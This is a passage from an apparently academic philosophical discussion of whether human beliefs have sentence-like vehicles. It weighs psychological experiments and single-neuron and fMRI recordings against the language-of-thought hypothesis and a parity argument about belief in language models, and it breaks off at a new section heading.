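A defender of the language of thought can also argue from how people think rather than from their neurons. If Ana learns, reasons and makes mistakes the way someone with sentence-like thoughts would, that is evidence that she meets the sentential requirement, and her distributed codes must somehow carry that structure. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum 2023) collects evidence of this kind from several branches of psychology. It makes little use of systematicity, on which Fodor and Pylyshyn relied, and draws mostly on studies of perception, infants, animals and snap judgments, where natural language seems least likely to explain the results.

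### Six properties that should come together

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe six properties of a language-like format. A representation has discrete constituents if you can remove one part and keep the others, as with "red" in "a red dog". Role-filler independence also requires roles for the constituents to fill. An unordered set containing dogs, cats and chasing has discrete constituents but no roles, so it doesn't specify which animal is chasing.

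In predicate-argument structure, one part picks out something and another describes it, and the whole is true or false, as in "the terrier is out". The authors require both the content and its vehicle, the inner state that carries it, to have this structure.

Logical operators are parts that mean "not", "and", "or" or "if" and work the same way whatever they apply to. Inferential promiscuity means that a system can use a representation in many kinds of inference, automatically and without natural language. Abstract conceptual content, such as *bottle*, specifies no particular shape or colour.

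The authors don't treat any of these properties as strictly necessary. A format is more language-like the more of them it has. They hypothesize that the properties cluster, so finding discrete constituents in a mental system makes it more likely that the system also has abstract content, even though the tests for the two are very different.

Piccinini objects that four of the six properties are common outside language. Pictograms can be discrete parts of a larger picture. A circuit that performs the same operation on whatever it receives shows a kind of role-filler independence. Any format can take part in inference, and ordinary neural networks represent abstract categories. He thinks even all six together fall short of his minimum for a language of thought, which is subjects and predicates that combine into sentences.

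Piccinini's criticism of the definitions seems too harsh, since a vehicle that really contained predicates, arguments and connectives would have roughly what he asks for. He is more persuasive about the evidence, because "predicate-argument structure" can describe something as modest as linking a colour to an object, and an experiment may establish only that.

### Keeping track of the terrier

When the terrier runs behind a hedge, Ana's visual system keeps a temporary record of it, which psychologists call an object file. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that these records are small mental sentences. People can keep tracking an object while its colour changes, or after they have forgotten its colour. They may remember whether a book was open but not what colour it was, or the reverse. They also sometimes remember one object's colour as another's. Some of these effects persist when people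 have to keep repeating words, which makes it hard for them to describe the objects to themselves.

Piccinini replies that tracking an object through changes shows only that the brain can bind properties to objects, which doesn't require a language of thought. Two other commentators, Attah and Machery, object that role-filler independence is too easy to find if swapped colours count as an instance of it.

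The published reply is that the timing of the swap matters. If the visual system detected colours and shapes separately and then combined them wrongly, the result could still be a single picture without separable parts. The swaps cited as evidence happen later, after the system has stored the features together. If the stored record had faded as a whole, as researchers once thought it did, the evidence would have counted against the language-of-thought view.

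That is a good answer to the charge that their claim is trivial, and it supports the claim that there are separable parts. It is weaker evidence that one of the parts is a predicate. Entries on a lost-property form with boxes for colour, shape and condition could also be lost one at a time or copied onto the wrong form. They add that the visual system uses some features to decide which object is which and merely records others, much as "that red object is spherical" uses redness to pick out an object and sphericity to describe it. But a form can also have a box for identifying the item.

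Another commentary, Lupyan's (2023) *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, questions whether people's thoughts have roles that are independent of what fills them. It describes an experiment in which people had to sort scenes, without using words, by who was acting and who was acted on. About 40% didn't discover the rule in the time allowed. Those who did applied it more readily to agents that were typical or resembled the ones they had seen in training. Lupyan says this would be surprising if "agent" were a slot that worked the same way whatever filled it.

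The result is less damaging than it looks, because people can use a role in thought without noticing it as a basis for sorting. Many people use verbs well but couldn't sort a list of words into verbs and nouns. Still, the typicality effect is what we would expect if the role and its filler were partly blended.

### Learning what a wudsy is

In a 2016 study, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues taught adults invented concepts by example. A "wudsy", for instance, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. They also built model learners, each with its own inner language, and compared them with the adults.

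Models of this kind look for a short formula that fits the examples, so a lot depends on which symbols are basic. Suppose one inner language has separate symbols for "not", "and" and "or", while another has only NAND, a connective that means "not both". The two can express the same concepts, but at different lengths:

| Concept | With "not", "and", "or" | With NAND only |
|---|---|---|
| blue or tall | blue or tall (3 symbols) | (blue NAND blue) NAND (tall NAND tall) (7 symbols) |
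| not both blue and tall | not (blue and tall) (4 symbols) | blue NAND tall (3 symbols) |

A learner that prefers short formulas should find "blue or tall" the easier concept if it has the first language, and the harder one if it has the second. Which concepts people find harder is therefore evidence about which symbols they have.

According to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, models resembled people least when they stored only simple features, similarity to earlier examples, or a bias towards one answer. Models with a single connective matched people better, and models with a full set of connectives better still. Adding quantifiers such as "all" and "some" improved the match further, but adding more powerful quantifiers that range over properties did not.

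Piccinini thinks that this evidence is consistent with there being no language of thought. A unit that switches on when at least one of its two inputs is active computes "or", but it contains no symbol for "or" that could appear in another thought. He is right that people could learn such concepts without a language of thought, but this doesn't explain why models that use some connectives match people better than models that use others with the same expressive power. That difference is evidence about the form of what people learn, though the researchers compared only the models they built. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that it would take further evidence to show that people actually use such formulas, and that other kinds of neural network may turn out to match people as well.

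Lupyan suspects that natural language is responsible. The objects in the study had features that are easy to name, such as colour and shape, and other experiments show that people learn even simple rules less well when the features are hard to name. He also points out that Piantadosi's team said its results were not about children, and that Piantadosi later argued that people could learn "and" and "or" instead of starting with them. The last point matters for Fodor's claim that concepts are innate, but not much for the sentential requirement, because a symbol Ana learned at four is still a symbol.

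Lupyan's other example is "one or the other, but not both", which people find notoriously hard. Whether this counts against an inner logic depends on which connectives that logic has. With only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest obvious formula is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", which has eight symbols, so we should expect the concept to be hard. But the full set of connectives in Piantadosi's study also included "if and only if", which shortens the formula to "not (A if and only if B)". That has four symbols, the same as "not (A and B)". If every symbol took a learner the same effort, the concept's difficulty would be a problem for a language that includes "if and only if".

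The authors answer Lupyan that people's reasoning errors come mostly from how the mind stores and updates beliefs, not from the beliefs' format. They add that inner operators need not behave like those of formal logic or English. The first point is fair, since someone with sentence-like beliefs can still reason badly if they fail to retrieve the relevant ones. The second makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the less it specifies about the operators, the fewer results could count against it.

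### Rewards hidden in cups

Other experiments test logical inference in infants and animals. An experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups behind a screen, then shows that one cup is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, choose the other cup without looking inside it. They seem to reason that the reward is in A or B, isn't in A, and must therefore be in B.

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey saw that a child could pass the two-cup task without connecting the possibilities with "or". The child could think separately that the reward may be in A and that it may be in B, then drop the first thought when A turns out to be empty. Mody and Carey's 2016 version therefore used four cups and two rewards, one hidden in A or B and the other in C or D. When the experimenter shows that A is empty, a child who has connected A and B with "or" knows that B contains a reward, while C and D remain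 uncertain. A child with four separate thoughts about where a reward may be has three left, and should choose B only about a third of the time.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that two-and-a-half-year-olds, who pass the two-cup task, fail this one. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds succeed, and the five-year-olds do best. In a modified version, an African grey parrot called Griffin did better than the five-year-olds, choosing the certain cup on nearly every trial when guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Olive baboons had more moderate success.

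The authors suspect that the youngest children fail because four cups are a lot to remember. In their response they cite a task with two transparent gumball machines, one that must deliver the gumball the child wants and one that only might. Three-year-olds chose the right machine about 90% of the time. There is also some evidence from twelve-month-olds, who watched one of two hidden objects, say a snake and a ball, go into a cup but couldn't see which. When the snake then appeared elsewhere, their looking times suggested that they expected the ball to be in the cup. Their pupils dilated and their eyes moved as adults' did when drawing the same conclusion. Carey doubts that this is logical inference. She thinks infants may just pair each object they remember with one they see.

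These results have an advantage over the wudsy study, since infants and baboons aren't talking to themselves. But even success with four cups doesn't require a symbol for "or". Suppose Griffin has four mental maps, one for each possible arrangement of the rewards: A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. When he sees that A is empty, he discards the first two maps. Both remaining maps show a reward in B, but only one shows a reward in C and only one shows a reward in D, so he picks B. Something in Griffin has to treat the maps as alternatives, but the procedure that discards them could do that without a sentence containing "or". Piccinini says much the same of the two-cup task. He takes it to show that some animals make inferences equivalent to ones with "not" and "or", which a mind without a language of thought could make.

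### Logic in snap judgments

Psychologists measure implicit attitudes, which are quick evaluations of others, by timing how fast people sort names together with pleasant or unpleasant words. A common view is that these attitudes are associations, so that hearing a name alongside unpleasant words is enough to make the name seem unpleasant.

Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham tested this in 2021 with invented people. Participants read, for example, that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. Then one of the shapes appeared. Ibbonif's name had appeared with one good word and one bad word, so association alone should have left people neutral. But those who saw the pentagon formed a negative implicit attitude towards Ibbonif and the group he belonged to. People who read an "if" sentence but never saw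 a shape formed no attitude either way.

In another of their studies, the premises supported no conclusion. For example, an "if" sentence mentioned a green circle, but an orange square appeared. A separate question identified the participants who were prone to the relevant fallacy. Their implicit attitudes changed as if the inference were valid, while the other participants' attitudes did not change. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite work in which a single statement had a larger effect on implicit attitudes than 37 pairings of a group with pleasant or unpleasant things.

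Piccinini takes this evidence more seriously than the rest of their list. He accepts that it fits representations that function as predicates and combine with others that function as subjects. But it doesn't suggest that the brain encodes these representations digitally, so it supports a nonclassical language of thought just as well as a classical one.

An obvious objection is that the participants were reading sentences, so they may have been reasoning in inner speech. Language-of-thought proponents reply that inner speech takes up verbal working memory, and that people remain sensitive to logic when that memory is busy. For example, people are slower to reject "penguins fly" when it follows validly from "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds" than when it doesn't follow from what they have read, even when asked only whether the statement is believable. People who judge validity correctly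 can also do so under time pressure and while holding other things in memory.

This makes it unlikely that participants silently recite the argument. But they still have to understand the sentences, and everyone agrees that this involves keeping track of sentence structure. People might also store an attitude in a different form from the reasoning that produced it. Someone might use the structure of the "if" sentence to work out that Ibbonif is malicious, and then keep only a bad feeling linked to his name. That feeling would be the kind of association the experiment was meant to rule out, even though the person reached it by logical reasoning.

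### Mental programs for zigzags and squares

Other work studies patterns instead of sentences. *Symbols and mental programs*, by Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, proposes that people have several inner languages, for shapes, music, mathematics and so on. Each works like a small programming language whose instructions can contain other instructions. In the paper's notation, Repeat2[Repeat2(A) Repeat2(B)] produces the sequence AABBAABB.

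In one experiment, dots appeared one after another at the eight corners of an octagon, and participants had to remember the order. Eight locations is more than people can usually hold in mind, and participants made errors more than half the time when the sequence was irregular. They did much better when it traced arcs, squares or zigzags.

If the corners of a flat-topped octagon are numbered clockwise from 1 at the upper right to 8 at the upper left, the order 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5 makes a zigzag. Someone could memorise the eight numbers or store a short program: begin at 1, cross to the mirror-image corner, and do this four times, each time starting one corner further round. The length of the shortest such program predicted how hard people found a sequence to remember and how well they anticipated the next dot, which they could often do after seeing only three to five. Preschoolers showed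 this effect, as did Mundurucu people in the Amazon with little or no schooling.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe similar results from experiments in which people had to find the odd shape in a group. French adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults with no formal education all performed more like a model that lists a shape's geometric properties than like several image-recognition networks. Dehaene and colleagues report that simpler models without symbols are enough to explain other primates' performance.

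Piccinini agrees that people compress regular sequences and that the compressed form depends on the order and nesting of the operations. He denies that this form must be language-like or digital. He guesses that repeated practice, especially at school, builds a compact code for seeing and producing regular patterns, perhaps with help from natural language. The results from preschoolers and the Mundurucu show that people don't need much schooling to benefit from regularity. But according to Piccinini, both groups performed somewhere between monkeys and schooled adults, which is compatible with his explanation.

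Even if Dehaene's account is right, it doesn't bear directly on belief. "Repeat four times" is an instruction, and instructions can't be true or false. A person could have structured programs for drawing a zigzag and still have no sentence-like vehicle for the belief that the line on the page is a zigzag. The experiments support the more general claim that human brains can build complex representations by nesting simpler ones, in some code or other.

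### What a machine would have to show

If this reply succeeds, premise 3 of the parity argument is false for at least some human thinking, and the strong version fails. The sentential requirement then concerns functional organisation, meaning how a system's representations combine and what it can do with them. None of the six properties is defined in terms of neurons or silicon. People would have to meet this requirement too, and would pass because experiments on tracking, learning and inference show that they have these properties.

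Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that a neural network might implement a language of thought, and they say such a network should have their six properties. In the letter *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought* (Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues, 2022), they and ten other researchers treat as open questions whether neural networks already owe some of their success to language-like structure and, if so, which symbols and rules they use.

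Someone who says that a machine passes would still need evidence, and good performance may not be enough. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe a 2020 study of three image-recognition networks that had learned to tell circles from squares. The networks classified a large circle with a jagged outline as a square and a square with a wavy outline as a circle, because they relied on small stretches of the outline and ignored the overall shape. Their scores on ordinary pictures had not revealed this. These are old networks of a different kind from language models, but the example shows why unusual mistakes can reveal more than a high score. The case for human mental sentences also relies on which concepts people find hard and which errors they make.

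### Why some mental sentences are not enough

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call their claim "somewhat modest". They say that many formats in many parts of the mind are language-like, but they accept that the mind also uses images, associations and other formats. The sentential requirement applies to every belief, so it is false if any of Ana's beliefs take the form of an inner map.

The experiments leave most beliefs untested. An object file is a short-lived record of something in view, and a program for a zigzag is more like a plan than a belief. None of the studies examined the format of a long-held belief, such as Ana's belief that dogs chase cats.

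Piccinini thinks there is better evidence for language-like representation in people's use of language. They produce and understand sentences whose structure is only partly audible, and it is hard to see how they could do this unless their brains kept track of that structure. Many people also experience some of their thinking as inner speech. And some thoughts have grammatical features with no known counterpart outside natural language, such as the difference between "I left the gate open" and "she left the gate open". But people can represent a sentence without believing it. Ana can say "the terrier is indoors" to herself while watching it dig in the garden. To show that her beliefs have sentence-like vehicles, a defender of the language-of-thought view has to show that these representations also guide what she does and expects.

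A defender could reserve the word "belief" for sentence-like states, but few people use it that way. Under this definition, whether Ana believes that the bakery is opposite the park would depend on whether she stored this as a sentence or as a map, even if she would give the same directions either way.

A weaker requirement would be more plausible, on which a believer must have some sentence-like thoughts but need not have one for each belief. Adults would meet it even on Piccinini's evidence. Baboons and infants would meet it only if the more disputed evidence from cups and object files holds up. But the weaker requirement is less useful to a critic of machine belief. If a language model had some sentence-like states, the critic could no longer deny that it believes that dogs chase cats just because it lacks an inner sentence with that content.

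Either version also needs a rule for what counts as sentence-like, and a list of properties that come in degrees doesn't provide one. Mandelbaum and colleagues say that a system may have some of the six properties and lack others, and that evidence for operators such as "not" and "or" in perception is thin. If an object file counts as sentence-like without logical operators, the standard is fairly low, and machines may meet it too. If the operators are essential, Ana's state when she simply sees that the terrier is out may not qualify.

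## What recordings show about how brains encode concepts and propositions

Premise 2 of the parity argument is that human brains use distributed population codes. The most direct evidence comes from electrodes fine enough to detect spikes from single neurons. Surgeons implant these in people only for medical reasons, often to find where epileptic seizures begin, and some patients agree to look at pictures or listen to stories while the electrodes are in place. Researchers typically record from a few dozen neurons at most in a session, out of the brain's 86 billion, and only in places that suited the treatment.

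### How many cells can represent one thing

In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys moving an arm in eight directions. Of the 323 cells they studied closely, 241 changed their firing in an orderly way with the direction of movement. Each of these cells fired fastest for one direction and gradually more slowly for directions further from it. An intermediate rate in one cell could therefore accompany at least two movements, one on either side of the cell's best direction.

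The team later showed how to recover the direction by combining cells. They gave each cell an arrow in its best direction, made the arrow as long as the change in the cell's firing, and added up the arrows. Suppose four cells respond best to rightward, upward, leftward and downward movement, and the change in each equals the cosine of the angle between its best direction and the actual one. If the monkey moves its arm 30 degrees above rightward, the changes are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. A negative change reverses the arrow, so the leftward cell's arrow points right and the downward cell's arrow points up. The arrows add up to 1.73 rightward and 1 upward, which is 30 degrees above rightward. In the monkeys, the sum over the recorded cells pointed close to where the arm went.

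This is a standard example of a population code, but it encodes a direction, which has no subject or predicate and can't be true or false. A brain could use such a code to control arm movements and still represent dogs in some other way.

### Cells that respond to one person

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human cells whose firing looked much more like a local code. The team recorded 993 units (single neurons, or a few that the electrode can't tell apart) in the medial temporal lobes of eight patients. This region includes the hippocampus and is essential for memory. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other women. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells.

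A cell that responds to a picture of Halle Berry may also respond to many things the researchers didn't show. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such a cell responds to roughly 0.5% of the things a person might recognise, or fifty things for someone who recognises 10,000. If researchers show that person pictures of a hundred of those things, chosen at random, the cell has a 61% chance of responding to none of them and a 30% chance of responding to exactly one. About three-quarters of the cells that respond at all would therefore respond to a single picture and seem to be dedicated to it.

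Concept cells are also easy to find. If only one neuron stood for Halle Berry, an electrode would have almost no chance of landing beside it. Concept cells are therefore better evidence for a sparse distributed code than for a local one.

### Cells that respond to mixtures

Unlike concept cells, many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have no recognisable subject. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order, then either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Many of the neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular position during only one version of the task.

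Such mixing can be useful. Suppose neuron X is on when the monkey has seen a certain picture, neuron Y is on during the recognition task, and a downstream neuron should fire when exactly one of them is on. The downstream neuron can't do this by applying a single threshold to a weighted sum of X and Y. But if it also receives input from a neuron Z, which is on when X and Y are both on and off otherwise, then X + Y − 2Z equals 1 when it should fire and 0 when it shouldn't. Rigotti and colleagues found that such mixing was weaker on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied on it. So a neuron that seems to have no simple meaning may really have none, rather than one that experimenters haven't yet found.

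### Word meanings in human neurons

Recordings from people listening to speech bear more directly on the contents of belief. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. They sorted the words that people heard into nine categories, such as food, animals and actions. About one neuron in six responded differently to at least one category than to the others, and most of these selective neurons did so for only one category. A computer program using the combined activity of all the selective neurons identified the category of new words 36% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

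The neurons responded to meaning more than to sound, since their activity differed more between "sun" and "son" than between "son" and "dad". Their responses also depended on the sentence around the word. Jamali and colleagues scored each neuron's selectivity from 0 (the same response to every category) to 1 (a response to one category only). In one group of patients, the average fell from 0.34 to 0.19 when the patients heard the same words in random order. However, a neuron that responds to animals doesn't distinguish dogs from cats, and the combined activity of these neurons identified only a word's category.

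Recordings from the hippocampus suggest a code that is even more mixed. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes 498 neurons from 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of storytelling. The researchers grouped neurons with similar responses into thirteen sets and tested whether the words that drove each set were related in meaning. The words were more closely related than a random selection in only one set, about as closely related in eight, and less closely related in four. The researchers also simulated a population of concept cells, and the real neurons responded to far more words than the simulated ones.

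One caution is that the most detailed maps of what each neuron responds to come from a statistical model's predictions for 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard. But the team got the same results when it repeated the analysis with a different kind of model.

The apparent conflict between these results and concept cells may reflect how researchers chose their evidence. Researchers who study concept cells usually look for pictures that make some neuron fire strongly, then test those pictures further, whereas Yan and Hayden sampled neurons broadly while people listened to ordinary speech. Both kinds of neuron could exist, and premise 2 doesn't depend on which is more common, because both codes are distributed.

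Recordings elsewhere also point to distributed coding. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* reports that, in three patients, small populations of neurons in the temporal cortex carried both speech sounds and word meanings in distributed form. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports that, in people fluent in English and Spanish, some neurons responded similarly to "earth" and "tierra". But its lead author, Xinyuan Yan, said in a Baylor College of Medicine article that the brain "does not appear to rely on one-to-one translation cells".

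### Whether the parts survive a change of context

A distributed code could still be sentence-like if its patterns keep their meaning in new combinations. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) looked for something like this in 3,109 neurons from 16 patients. Each patient saw a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", and then two pictures to compare.

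The activity of 597 neurons depended on the picture, and for 524 of these the question made no detectable difference. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired for every picture when the question was "Older?". Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations, such as a train when the question was which image was brighter. With four pictures and five questions, a brain needs nine patterns if it represents pictures and questions separately, and twenty if it has one for each combination.

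This is good evidence of reusable parts, though Bausch and colleagues used pictures that had already made some neuron fire, which inflates the number of picture neurons. Encoding a picture and a question is also not the same as having a belief. If the patient decided that the biscuit was older than the train, some brain state had to carry that judgment too, and the experiment wasn't designed to find it.

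*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports another study, in which patients learned and then recalled two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97% responded equally in both stories during learning, and all of them did during recall. The researchers could tell from the neurons who a story was about, but not which story it was. *Evidence of a completely different coding of memories in humans* (Quian Quiroga, 2025) contrasts this with rodents and monkeys, whose hippocampal activity changes with context.

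Other results don't fit this picture. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, report neurons that respond to a whole remembered episode but not to any of its elements. Yan and Hayden found that neurons' responses to meaning shifted from story to story in all 15 patients, although the activity patterns for different words kept similar relations to one another. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* proposes that the hippocampal response to a word blends in the responses to the words around it.

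This disagreement matters for premise 3, which denies that the codes people use for beliefs are sentence-like. A pattern for Ana's neighbour that stays the same in every memory of him could be a constituent of those memories, whereas a neuron that stands for a whole episode has no parts that mean anything by themselves. Patterns that shift together are harder to classify because they can change while keeping their relations to one another, as the buildings on a street map do when someone rotates it. Whether a shifting pattern counts as the same constituent may depend on whether the neurons that receive it respond to its position or only to its relations with other patterns.

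### Who did what to whom

The closest evidence about whole propositions comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people reading sentences made of the same words, such as "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck". A computer program could use activity in part of the left temporal lobe to identify which of the two a person was reading. Activity there also predicted how the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded to sentences such as "The grandfather kicked the baby" and "The baby kicked the grandfather".

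In a second experiment, one patch of this area carried information about who acted, and a neighbouring patch about who was acted on. Frankland and Greene compared the patches to computer registers, which hold the current values of variables. But each patch could hold its value as a distributed pattern. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* explains the first result in this way, with groups of neurons in one area that represent a word's identity and connect to groups elsewhere that represent its role.

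A study with a larger set of sentences found a more complicated result. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences. (James Fodor is not Jerry Fodor, who is known for the language of thought hypothesis.) One sentence was "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and in another the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. The team measured how similar the brain's responses to each pair of sentences were and compared these similarities with the predictions of several models.

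For sentence pairs that shared many words, a model that averaged the meanings of the words had a correlation of −0.204 with the brain data. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, averaged −0.045. A model that kept a separate slot for each role did best, at 0.070. This supports the claim that brain activity reflects who did what to whom, but 0.070 is a very weak correlation. People's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain data, which the researchers found surprising. It is therefore unclear how much of the readers' understanding the scans captured.

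Recordings of single neurons have also begun to show grammatical structure. *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* reports that, while people were speaking, some neurons in their frontal and temporal cortex tracked the grammatical relations between words and others tracked the boundaries between phrases. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations* reports that hippocampal cells selective for a particular noun fired again when people read a pronoun that referred to it. In a conference abstract, Belanger, Franch and colleagues (2025) report that grammatical case, the difference between "she" and "her", shifts the activity of a population of neurons in a consistent direction.

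All these results come from people who were using language, which is where Piccinini expects to find language-like representation. Research on how the brain supports the meaning of whole sentences has "only just started", according to *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production*.

### Predicates in the navigation system

Defenders of the language of thought also draw on recordings, mostly in rats. Kazanina and Poeppel argued in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* (2023) that the cells rats use to navigate already do much of what inner symbols would have to do. For example, a border cell fires when a rat is right beside something that blocks its path. Kazanina and Poeppel read the cell as a predicate, BOUNDARY(X), where X is the patch of space the cell responds to. The predicate's value is "true" when the cell fires and "false" otherwise.

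Border cells are abstract in what they respond to. They fire at walls of different colours and textures and at the edge of a sheer drop. One cell fired beside a newly added wall but stopped when researchers lifted the wall so that it no longer blocked the rat. Object cells fire near any object, familiar or not, even in the dark. Kazanina and Poeppel take this as role-filler independence, since the cell responds the same way to any object, and they suggest that other neurons encode which object it is. Human concept cells could then serve as names.

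Thought also requires combining predicates. Some cells fire only when the rat is at a border and facing a certain way, but Kazanina and Poeppel accept that a fixed cell for each combination isn't enough. They rely instead on cells that respond to a combination of place and head direction. A cell that fires when the rat faces south in the north-east corner of one enclosure may fire in another when the rat faces south in the middle. They conclude that the brain must work out the combination anew in each setting.

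The predicate reading requires so little that a kitchen smoke alarm satisfies it. The alarm responds to smoke from toast or candles, and to kinds of smoke it has never been exposed to. We could write its state as SMOKE(kitchen), but no part of the alarm stands for the kitchen, so there is nothing to swap for a part that stands for the bedroom. A border cell seems similar, because its responses fix its patch of space, and it has no separate part for that patch that the brain could exchange for another.

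Cells that represent different places in different rooms raise another problem, because a word that meant the corner in one room and the middle in the next would be hard to use in sentences. Kazanina and Poeppel suggest that such changes let a limited number of cells represent whatever matters at the moment. Variables in a computer program work like this, but the program also keeps track of what each variable currently stands for, and the brain would need some way to do the same.

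Kazanina and Poeppel leave open how neurons represent "not", "or", "if" and "all", and how they represent predicates that relate two things, such as "chase". The parts they find in rats are therefore not yet enough for the belief that dogs chase cats. But their evidence weakens the claim that neurons can't support abstract categories that apply to new cases.

### Whether synapses are the wrong kind of memory

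Kazanina and Poeppel also draw on an argument by the psychologist Randy Gallistel. On the standard view, brains store what they learn by changing the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons. Gallistel thinks synaptic strengths can't store facts in a form a brain could compute with.

One of Gallistel's favourite examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads straight home. An ant 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest must travel 50 metres in a particular direction. Something in the ant must keep running totals that it can add to and read out. A synapse that strengthens when two events occur together doesn't keep such a total. It could reach the same strength through a few recent pairings or through many old ones whose effect had partly faded, and no other neuron could recover which had happened. Gallistel suspects that the real memory lies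 inside neurons, perhaps in molecules such as RNA.

If he is right, premise 2 may be false of stored beliefs, since a molecule in one cell could hold an entire item. But the argument is much stronger against a single synapse than against many. Connections can jointly store information that none stores alone, as even those in Network A do with its sixteen statements about animals. Kazanina and Poeppel acknowledge proposals for building symbols out of such patterns, though they find them contrived.

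In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues labelled hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box, and gave the mice a drug that prevented the usual strengthening of synapses. The mice later showed little fear of the box, but they froze when the researchers used light to activate the labelled cells. The memory had apparently survived without the strengthening, as Gallistel might have hoped. But Ryan and colleagues proposed that the mice stored it in the pattern of connections between cells, which would still be a distributed memory.

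### Why a spike is not a digit

Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that spikes shouldn't be treated as digits, even though a neuron either fires or doesn't at any moment. A neuron's effect on the rest of the brain usually depends on how fast and when it fires, and both vary continuously.

Suppose a neuron fires 2, 9 and 12 milliseconds after a sound. If we divide time into five-millisecond windows starting at the sound, and write 1 for a window with a spike and 0 for one without, the first four windows give 1110. If the windows start 2.5 milliseconds earlier, the first four give 1010. The spikes are the same in both cases, so the digits depend on our choice of windows.

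For the spikes to be digits, the brain itself would have to determine where each time window begins. Its rhythms might do this, and the cells that combine place with head direction fire mostly at certain points in a slow hippocampal wave. But anyone who proposes this would have to show that the timing of spikes within a window makes no difference to the receiving neurons.

Piccinini objects that predicates like those Kazanina and Poeppel propose would be thoroughly nonclassical. A border cell's firing varies by degrees, so reading it as "true" or "false" requires choosing a cut-off. He accepts that neural representations have parts. In his view, the spike trains of single neurons make up patterns over populations, and what a pattern represents depends largely on what its parts represent and how they combine. But the same is true of a visual scene, so this dependence on parts doesn't amount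 to grammar.

His point about spikes supports premise 3 only if "sentence-like" means made of digital symbols. Even then, large groups of neurons might settle into discrete states.

### The missing recordings of stored beliefs

None of these experiments identifies the brain state that carries a belief the person already held. Most record brain activity while someone looks at a picture or hears or reads a word. Understanding a sentence doesn't require believing it, and may not even require being awake. Katlowitz (2025) reports that the hippocampus continued to process the meaning of speech in patients under general anaesthesia, who presumably couldn't judge whether what they heard was true.

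A few findings come closer to showing that neurons encode propositions. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a hippocampal neuron that fired to pictures of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* argues that concept cells encode factual knowledge of this kind. But the neuron would respond the same way if the patient believed that Nielsen was a pilot or that he was afraid of flying. At most, its response links the actor with aeroplanes, while a belief also specifies how they are related.

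To study belief, Sam Harris and colleagues (2008) scanned 14 adults as they judged whether statements were true, false or undecidable. Part of the prefrontal cortex was more active when people accepted a statement than when they rejected one. This is evidence about the attitude of accepting, but not about how the brain represents what the person accepts.

Researchers have gone furthest with mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues labelled hippocampal cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box. They then used light to activate those cells while giving the mice shocks in a different box. When the mice returned to the harmless box, they froze, although they had never been shocked there. If we say these mice believed the box was dangerous, then the researchers had found and altered a scattered population of cells that was part of the belief's physical basis.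 They had not shown whether some of those cells represented the box and others represented danger.

To do the same for Ana's belief that dogs chase cats, researchers would need to find a state that persists while she thinks about something else, and show that changing it changes what she says about dogs and cats and how she acts around them. Electrodes in patients record activity but not the strengths of thousands of connections, and the mouse experiments relied on genetically altered neurons.

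The weak version of the parity argument doesn't need such a discovery. Nobody has found a sentence in Ana's brain that means "dogs chase cats", so a critic who points out that nobody has found one in a language model hasn't identified a difference between them. People credited one another with beliefs long before anyone had recorded from a neuron.

The strong version is harder to defend. Recordings support premise 2 for people's active representations of things and words, but the argument requires it for beliefs. The natural reason to extend it is that a belief about dogs and cats includes distributed representations of dogs and cats. But if the belief is built from these patterns, and they mean the same in other beliefs, then it has reusable parts, and premise 3 is false on the looser reading of "sentence-like". If the belief isn't built from them, recordings of how the brain represents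 dogs and cats are much weaker evidence about the belief's vehicle.

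## Whether a distributed code can have sentence-like structure

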